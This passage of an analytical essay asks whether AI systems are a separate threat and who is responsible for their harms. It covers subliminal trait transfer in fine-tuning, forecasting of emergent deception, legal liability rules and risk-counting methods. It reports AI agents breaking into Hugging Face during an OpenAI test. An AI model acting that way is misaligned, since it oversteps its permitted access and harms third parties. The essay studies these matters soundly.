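In the cases so far, a person who searched the training material could have found the relevant idea in it, whether that was a villain, a security flaw or a principle. In an experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, the idea seemed to be missing from the training material altogether. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one copy of a model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a second copy on the rest. The second copy sometimes names cats as its favorite animal far more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

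No person could detect a preference for cats in "412, 533, 654". But Nief and colleagues show that the effect is fragile. It occurred when they fine-tuned models with LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original network unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size, faded for larger ones and vanished when the researchers trained the whole network. It also depended on the introductory prompt. One model chose wolves about 9 per cent of the time before training. Afterwards it chose them 50 per cent of the time with the same prompt as in training, but only 13 per cent of the time with no prompt.

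Nief and colleagues conclude that the numbers are an unreliable way to pass on a trait. Their explanation may not cover every case, because Cloud's group also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The experiment is also weaker evidence than it first seems that machines have left human ideas behind. The preference began as an English sentence that a researcher typed. It then spread in a new way, through material that means nothing to people. So even when conduct originates in a human idea, someone who inspects the training data may be unable to see that idea.

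### Whether anyone could have predicted it

The decision argument requires that nobody *could* have foreseen the choices, not just that nobody did, so a way of predicting them would cast doubt on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of over 5,000 questions to measure how well anyone can make such predictions. Each question names a model, a set of training examples and a failing such as deception or flattery, and asks whether training on those examples will make the failing noticeably more common.

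Leading AI models did about as well as chance when the researchers simply asked them. On a set of questions where the correct answer was yes half the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 51 per cent. Models that tried to forecast the effect of training on themselves did worse than chance.

A purpose-built forecaster did better. One AI model searches the training examples for signs of misconduct, and a second rates how strongly and how broadly they push towards it. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often the failing appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained already was to it. The forecaster was right 69.7 per cent of the time. Given one case in which a failing emerged and one in which it did not, it gave the first a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers had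 developed it on weaker models and different data, so its accuracy did not come from having seen the answers.

Some of the surprise therefore looks temporary. A developer with a better forecaster would be surprised less often, just as nobody would be surprised by the fund manager's second fraud. The gain is modest so far. When Chen and colleagues used the forecaster's ratings to remove suspect examples from a real set of training conversations, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

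The forecaster also based its predictions on the training examples and the record of other models, not on anyone's intentions. It predicts only whether a type of failing will become more common, not specific events such as an agent breaking into Hugging Face on a particular day in July.

The word "could" in the premise is therefore too strong, because nobody knows how good such forecasts will become. The experiments support the narrower claim that the ideas of both makers and writers have a large influence on what a model tends to do, but that neither group has so far been able to tell from its own ideas which harmful acts will result. That is enough for the decision argument, which would hold even if forecasting were perfect, because predicting which act an agent will select is different from selecting it.

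## Whether a separate threat is also a separate culprit

Even if an AI agent selects a harmful act that no person selected, the company behind it may still be to blame. A company facing a lawsuit would welcome the conclusion that only the agent is to blame, while some critics dislike that conclusion so much that they deny the agent selected anything. Both positions assume that a separate source of harm must also answer for the harm.

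Modern law makes no such assumption. In his 2005 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Antony Honoré explains that the law treats animals, vehicles and fires as causes of harm, but only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible for it. People can also be legally responsible for harm they did not cause. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over at work, the employer may have to pay, and so may the driver. In Honoré's account, the employer pays because the law makes employers bear the risk of what their employees do.

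### An act that breaks the chain

An AI company's most promising legal argument would be that something else came between its conduct and the harm. Honoré and his fellow legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed the standard account of such intervening acts. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* summarizes it as holding that a third party breaks the chain of causation only by a "free, voluntary and informed act". If a doctor negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the resulting child grows up to commit a murder, the doctor is not responsible for the murder, even though it would not have happened without the doctor's mistake.

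The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on the subject, by Michael Moore, lists what English and American courts look for in the second person. That person must act after the first person, contribute significantly to the harm, and have a motive that the first person did not supply. They must also act voluntarily, without coercion, and usually with intent or recklessness rather than mere carelessness. They must be a responsible agent, which rules out people who are very young, insane or very drunk.

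Suppose a warehouse owner forgets to lock a side door one evening, and a passer-by ends up with a broken arm. In one version, a sober adult walks in, picks up a crowbar and attacks the passer-by. The attacker meets every condition on the list, so he is responsible for the injury and the owner usually isn't. A court might make an exception if the owner had a duty to guard against that kind of crime.

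In another version, the warehouse's guard dog comes out and knocks the passer-by down. The dog acted after the owner and on its own impulse, but it is not a responsible agent, so its act does not break the chain of causation. The owner is still responsible for leaving the door open. If the dog was known to be dangerous, the owner might have to pay even if someone else had left the door open.

Suppose a robot that carries stock and plans its own routes goes out through the door, takes a short cut along the pavement and hits the passer-by. No person chose that route, so the robot passes the decision test. But it was doing a job the owner had given it, and the law does not recognize it as a responsible agent, so the owner is in the same position as with the dog. The result would also be the same if a four-year-old wandered in and threw a hammer out of the door, because a small child's choice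 of a harmful act does not break the chain.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face fail on the same points, since OpenAI gave them their goal and they are not responsible agents in law. Recklessness can be enough to break the chain of causation, but only if a responsible agent was reckless, so Anthropic's description of its own models as reckless does not by itself help a company's case. An artificial person of the kind Deutsch imagines might meet all of Moore's conditions, and courts would then have a harder question to decide.

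### The responsibility gap

The warehouse owner was at fault for leaving the door open. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody made a mistake. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would make such cases common.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

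A manual can't do this for a machine that changes its own rules as it works. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with its walk and finds that galloping saves its battery. While galloping, it runs into a small child and injures the child. The parents only switched it on. The engineers never told it to gallop, and they could not have prevented all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. Blaming the robot would be pointless, so nobody can be held responsible for the injury. Society could avoid this by giving up learning machines, but Matthias thinks that is unrealistic.

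Matthias focused mainly on machines that keep learning after their makers sell them. The AI agents in the 2026 incidents had done most of their learning beforehand, but much of his argument still applies, because their makers could not predict which harmful acts would result.

Some critics deny there is a gap. Sony would know that a robot which experiments with its walk might hit someone, though not when or how, and it would be choosing to sell the robot to families anyway. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote about elevators that learn, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings. In another footnote, he dismisses statistical predictions because they can't rule out a particular error. But people are often responsible for risks they know only statistically. A driver who regularly runs red lights is responsible if he hits a pedestrian,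 even though he couldn't have predicted which one.

This reply works less well if the maker tested the robot thoroughly, gave clear warnings and took every reasonable precaution, because it is then hard to say what the maker did wrong. Matthias also describes a technician who steers a remote-controlled Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Perhaps some of the harm that learning machines do is also bad luck, though that is easier to accept for a lost vehicle than for an injured child.

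Another reply is that the law can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault, which lawyers call strict liability. Suppose an AI product earns its maker $600,000 a year but does $1 million of damage a year to other people, even though the maker takes every reasonable precaution. If the maker pays only when it is at fault, it keeps the $600,000 and the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability, it loses $400,000 a year and has good reason to withdraw the product. The maker doesn't need to predict any particular accident, because it can buy insurance priced on the average damage.

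Strict liability determines who pays but not who deserves blame. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, while this reply addresses only the legal kind. The child's parents might receive compensation and still feel that nobody has answered for what happened.

A related reply is that those who profit from a machine should bear its risks. This explains why it is fair to charge the maker and not, say, the taxpayer. It applies less well to a volunteer who gives a program away, and it doesn't show that the maker is to blame either.

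### What courts and legislators have decided

A small-claims case in Canada is the best-known test of whether a company can shift responsibility to its software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets for $1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

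Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it did not explain why. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's paraphrase, though news reports later attributed them to the airline. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

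The decision does not close Matthias's gap, because it depended on the airline's carelessness. A company that had tested its chatbot properly might have won. The tribunal also had no information about how the chatbot worked, so it did not consider whether a more independent system should be treated differently. But Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, since employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

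California has since barred the argument by statute. AB 316, which the law firm Baker Botts describes as narrow but targeted, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

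Defendants keep their other defenses. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. An AI company could argue, for example, that the harm would have happened anyway or that a customer had removed the safeguards. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did, which is close to Matthias's argument, so the law leaves part of the gap open even though it forbids blaming the machine.

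The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) argues for the law on the grounds that the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to test and monitor their products, and that people are responsible for the harm they cause, however sophisticated or autonomous their tools are. The bill's author added that companies that benefit from AI should be responsible for the harm it may do. Legislators acted before any defendant had won with the autonomy defense. Two business groups worried that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), the Senate amended the bill that September to clarify which defenses and evidence were still allowed.

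The European Union has gone further by applying strict liability to software. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove this in full, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. A manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

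In the preamble to its rules, the European Union distinguishes technologies from ideas much as the Morris worm case suggests. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product because it can cause damage when it runs. The rules exclude the contents of e-books and mere source code because information is not a product, but they include digital files that control a machine tool or a 3D printer. So a design can become a product once a machine can carry it out without a person having to read it.

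The preamble also says that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behavior causes. This is almost a direct answer to Matthias, but an incomplete one, because a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states can remove this defense in some circumstances, and Finland, which has long excluded it, intends to keep doing so.

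The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and a passenger in Moffatt's position could not because the loss was purely financial. National governments have also been slow to write the rules into their own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three of the 27 member states had finished by late summer, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

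These rules concern compensation, but Italy has also addressed blame by making it a crime to omit the required human oversight of a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* dates the new rules to 30 September 2026. Prosecutors there can identify a person who failed to supervise the machine without showing that anyone foresaw what it would do.

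### Why owners answer for dogs

Someone might conclude from this that an AI system is not a separate threat. They would argue that if the company is always held responsible, then the law treats the system as a tool, and the danger comes from the people who use it. The California committee's reference to "tools" seems to support this reading.

But the same argument would show that dogs are not a separate threat. The ordinary rules about hitting people are enough when a man hits his neighbor with a stick, but the law needs special rules for dangerous dogs because a dog can bite someone while its owner is asleep or shouting at it to stop. Owners answer for dogs because dogs act on their own. Employees are an even clearer case, since they make their own decisions and can be culprits themselves, yet their employers still have to pay for the harm they cause.

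AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't deny that this can happen, and it defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Some of its supporters thought the defense was false as well as unfair, and one group called it specious, but the law would work equally well if they were wrong. Legislators can ban an argument without settling whether it is true, so AB 316 isn't proof that AI systems make decisions either. Both Harari and someone who accepts Pitt's neutrality thesis could support the law.

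Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a framework would combine the two ideas, since the model would carry out the attack and the company would be liable for it.

Legislators could also make AI agents legally liable for what they do. Companies have no minds, but the law treats them as persons because this is useful. It could do the same for AI agents by giving each one a fund from which victims could claim. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, whom the California committee quotes, warns that this might let the people who profited from AI escape liability. That is a good reason not to do it, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous the agents are, since an agent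 would be just as likely to break into someone's computer whether or not it was a legal person.

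## How to count and counter the threat without counting it twice

People who study catastrophes usually start with a list of threats, then estimate how likely each one is and work out what would prevent it. If an AI system can be a separate threat, it seems to need its own entry next to pandemics and malicious people, but these entries overlap. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus, the attack belongs under all three, and anyone who adds up the entries will count it three times.

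### Lists of technologies

The best-known list comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through permanent collapse or tyranny. According to an online profile, *Toby Ord*, he gave 1 in 10 to unaligned AI (his term for misaligned systems), 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 to natural pandemics. His total, including other and unforeseen dangers, was 1 in 6. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

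In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how the dangers had changed in the nearly four years since *The Precipice*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because people were on course to emit less carbon than in the worst scenarios. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C to 2.5 to 4°C. He points out that lower emissions made people safer, while the narrower range only showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

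He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and a foundation that had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. None of this changed how the bombs work. An entry for a technology on this kind of list therefore covers the people and institutions around the device as well as the device itself, and the size of the entry doesn't show how much of the danger is separate from anyone's ideas.

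It is unclear whether the AI entry is an exception. "Unaligned" describes the system's own conduct and seems to leave out misuse, but Ord's chapter also mentions people who misuse powerful systems and a slow handover of control to machines, and he may or may not include these in the 1 in 10. In his later review, Ord discusses language models that could help people make pathogens under the heading of pandemics, which is sensible, but another author might put them under AI.

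Ord uses "risk factor" for something, such as a war between great powers, that may not cause an existential catastrophe directly but makes one more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI systems far short of superintelligence can be risk factors. An AI arms race, for example, might make war between the rivals more likely. If so, part of the nuclear entry also depends on AI.

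Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to assessing hazards one by one. Climate scientists also consider who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and how they respond. If people cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, the spraying might do little harm by itself. But if a nuclear war stopped it for years, the temperature would rise rapidly just when the survivors were least able to cope. Separate entries for spraying and nuclear war would not show how dangerous they are together. Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much a given process adds to the overall chance of extinction, by any plausible route.

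They also complain that researchers treat dangerous technologies as if they arrived by themselves, and so rarely consider stopping them. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses, and it seems to have curtailed research. Weather modification was probably easier for armies to give up than AI would be for companies, so the case is weak evidence that governments could stop AI. But it is evidence against the idea that people will inevitably develop any weapon they can. The complaint applies somewhat less than it did in 2021, because many people now openly call for a pause in AI development.

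### Lists of causes

Another approach is to divide one technology's risks by how the harm comes about. By 2019 most writers on AI distinguished misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically, from accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out structural risks, in which a technology pushes people towards dangerous choices by changing their situation.

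Their example is the European railways of 1914. Some historians think that interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect if it helped one state find another's hidden missile submarines. The other state, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, might shoot first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

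These categories assume different sources of danger. People who call a harm misuse blame someone's purpose and treat the technology as a tool. Those who call it an accident blame the system, or the engineers who built it carelessly. A structural explanation implies that changing one person's behavior would change the risk little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

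A machine that selects a harmful act has no obvious place in this scheme. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face would presumably count as an accident, along with a self-driving car's failure to recognize a cyclist. But unlike the car, the agents were alarmingly good at their task.

The categories also overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* counts some structural risks as accidents or misuse too. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligence between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. Anyone assigning a percentage to each category first has to decide where such cases go.

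*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tries to avoid overlaps by using a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI to sort each harm into one of six types.

| Type | What the creators expected or wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is accountable for the technology | Many firms' trading programs interact and crash the stock market |
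| Bigger than expected | No major effect on society | A free advice chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends quit their jobs |
| Worse than expected | A major effect, but no substantial risk | An email assistant wins approval by making its users nervous about one another |
| Willful indifference | Harm, as a side effect they were prepared to accept | A company ignores staff who warn that its profitable software creates problems for users |
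| Criminal weaponization | Harm, on behalf of criminals | Someone adapts delivery drones to carry explosives |
| State weaponization | Harm, on behalf of a state | An army uses drones for mass killing |

The stock market example is real, and the others are hypothetical. In 2010, trading programs from different companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, though people later reversed the damage.

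Critch and Russell chose their questions to show whom to hold accountable and where to intervene, and the types are useful for that. But the questions are about the creators, so they don't cover whether the machine selected the harmful act. The answers can also depend on how one describes the machine. OpenAI would not have expected a private test to affect society, so the Hugging Face intrusion looks "bigger than expected", the type that includes laboratory leaks. But OpenAI expected its models to have a large effect and knew they might be good at hacking. Asking the same questions about the models could therefore lead to "willful indifference", even though OpenAI had tried to isolate the models.

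Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have classified AI risks by whether a human or a machine causes the harm. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes their database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. These totals match the database's fourth version, which MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced in December 2025. The researchers could classify 1,480 of the risks by cause. They attributed 42 per cent of these to a decision or action by an AI system and 38 per cent to one by humans. The remaining 21 per cent came from humans and AI systems interacting, or had no clear cause. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

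The percentages are shares of entries, so the 42 per cent is evidence of what earlier authors wrote about, not of how much of the danger machines cause. The database doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is. It also includes both broad headings, such as "privacy risks", and narrower ones, such as leaks of sensitive information, so a subject gets more entries if those authors divided it more finely.

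Classifying risks by human or AI cause comes closest to the decision test, since it allows that a machine's act can be the source of a harm. But it encourages people to pick one cause where there are two. At OpenAI, for example, people left out protections and agents chose the target. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from such combinations and that dividing them into human and AI causes is a simplification.

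### Counting each catastrophe once

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse, 1 per cent by accident, and 3 per cent through harmful decisions of its own, and that these risks are independent. A careless author might list "malicious purposes, 2 per cent" and "the technology, 6 per cent", for a total of 8 per cent. But the 6 per cent already includes misuse, so the author has counted misuse twice.

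Even 6 per cent is slightly too high, because more than one of these things could happen, and simple addition counts those cases more than once. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance of avoiding all three:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 per cent.

The same method gives the risk that would remain if people could remove one source completely.

| Source removed | Chance of catastrophe left | Reduction in percentage points |
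|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0 |
| Malicious purposes | 4.0% | 1.9 |
| Accidents | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| The system's own harmful decisions | 3.0% | 2.9 |
| The technology itself | 0% | 5.9 |

Removing malicious purposes would eliminate about a third of the risk, and never building the technology would eliminate all of it. These shares add up to about 133 per cent because misuse is counted in both. It requires both a malicious person and the technology, so removing either would prevent it. Similarly, a house fire needs both fuel and oxygen, so the whole fire can be attributed to either.

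The knowledge behind the technology would also get 100 per cent if nobody could have built the technology without it. So the percentages show only how much risk would disappear without the machine or without the ideas that produced it, not which of them a catastrophe is "really" due to. And never building the technology would remove only the catastrophes that involve it. The malicious people would remain, and some of them would look for another weapon.

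Real dangers are also rarely independent. A race between companies, for example, could make misuse, accidents and harmful decisions all more likely. If the three invented figures are right but the catastrophes tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than 5.9 per cent. However the dangers are related, that chance must be between 3 per cent, the largest of the three figures, and 6 per cent, their sum.

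The same limits apply to longer lists. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report that experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for every one of 24 AI risks. Adding these chances would give an impossible total of more than 120 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 70 per cent (1 − 0.95^24). But the list has separate entries for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and a single attack could fall under both. If the entries overlapped almost completely, the overall chance could be little higher than that of the most likely entry.

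### Matching the remedy to the source

Secrecy protects knowledge and designs only until somebody else works them out, as the Livermore physicists did. Guarding plutonium makes more sense than censoring physics, because the scarcity of fissile material has done more than secrecy to stop people from building bombs.

Law and deterrence act on purposes through fear of punishment. People who want to bring about the apocalypse may not fear it, and it isn't clear what an AI agent would have to fear. Law and deterrence also do little about unintended harm, except where liability gives a company a reason to take care.

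Material controls work on devices, and some people want them for AI. Critch and Russell mention that in 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, proposed to the United States Senate that companies be required to report large clusters of AI chips, for example those with more than 1,000, as well as very large training runs and models. Like plutonium, advanced chips are hard to make, so controls on them could slow the training of a powerful model. But a finished model is a computer file, and running one copy takes far less computing than training it. Once someone steals or publishes the file, controlling it is more like controlling a bomb design than a bomb.

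A machine's own conduct calls for training and testing. Anthropic's experiments showed that some training carries over to unfamiliar situations and some doesn't, and that a test can miss the difference. Critch and Russell add that testing one copy may not show what a million copies will do. A chatbot that suggests a lunchtime walk in New York's Central Park gives one user good advice, but if a million copies suggest it on the same day, the park will be too crowded for anyone to enjoy the walk. They think an AI system should take account of how many copies of it are running, and usually act more cautiously when there are many.

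Slower development helps against all these sources. It delays the knowledge, the device and anything the machine might do on its own, and it gives malicious people less to work with. Nielsen describes a recent case in biology. Some scientists had been working towards mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Many of them then warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognize such organisms, and publicly abandoned the work. Their warning drew attention to the danger instead of keeping it secret, but no organism yet existed for anyone to steal.

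Slowing down also delays the benefits, and it does nothing about things that already exist, such as mines in a field. It is hardest when rivals have to do it together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defense secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Even if every government sincerely held that policy, they might all end up with the weapons once one suspected another of cheating. Within a country, a legislature can impose a rule on all the competitors, but no authority can impose one on states. The treaty that restricted CFCs shows that states can sometimes agree anyway.

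Some researchers would slow down only the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell which is which years in advance, and ask why this approach would be easier than a ban. Their doubt is reasonable for technologies that don't exist yet, but some protections are easier to judge. Ord recommends better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light in shared buildings. These would reduce the spread of a virus whether it came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist, so nobody would need to identify the source first.

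In other cases, acting on the wrong source achieves nothing. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better cameras would not have prevented the crash, because the emergency brake would still have been off.

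The switched-off brake and the pressure on the engineers were joint causes, like fuel and oxygen in a fire. Switching the brake back on would probably have saved the victim. But if the pressure had stayed the same, the engineers might have taken some other risk to make the car look good. This is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe think technical fixes are not enough by themselves.

### Whether obedience lowers the total

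In the invented example, the system's own harmful decisions are the largest source of risk, so making AI systems obedient looks like the best remedy, though Critch and Russell point out that people can also do society-wide harm by misusing aligned systems. Nielsen thinks alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, and the method made ChatGPT much more polite. In Nielsen's account, this was crucial to ChatGPT's success, which then helped start a race to build superintelligence.

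The disagreement is partly about quantities, and nobody knows the real figures. Suppose better training cuts the risk from the system's own decisions from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, but also makes AI so useful and widespread that the risk from misuse rises from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. If a third risk stays at 1 per cent, the total is 1 − (0.96 × 0.99 × 0.99), or 5.9 per cent, the same as before to one decimal place. If misuse rose only to 3 per cent, the total would fall to 4.9 per cent, and if it rose to 6 per cent, the total would be 7.9 per cent.

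Much also depends on whom the system obeys. A system that does whatever its user asks will help a terrorist as much as anyone else. But if it follows its makers' rules even when the user objects, it will refuse to help design a virus, and the same training reduces both misuse and harmful decisions by the system itself. Nielsen argues that such refusals won't last, because other people can cheaply retrain a model to remove them, and armies will want models without them. That is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, but they are still worth having if they stop most would-be attackers for a few years.

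Nielsen's argument also assumes that companies would have moved more slowly without the new method. Perhaps they would have, since few customers want a chatbot that insults them. But companies had strong reasons to look for another way to make their products polite, and might have found one that did less for safety. Alignment work probably lowers the total threat when it fixes a system that a company would have released anyway, but may raise it when it lets a company sell a system that customers would otherwise have rejected.

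Nielsen suggests judging safety work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defenses elsewhere. This test favors improving ventilation over making chatbots polite. It is less helpful for judging work such as OpenAI's monitoring system, which makes it easier for the company to keep developing more capable agents but might also have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion.
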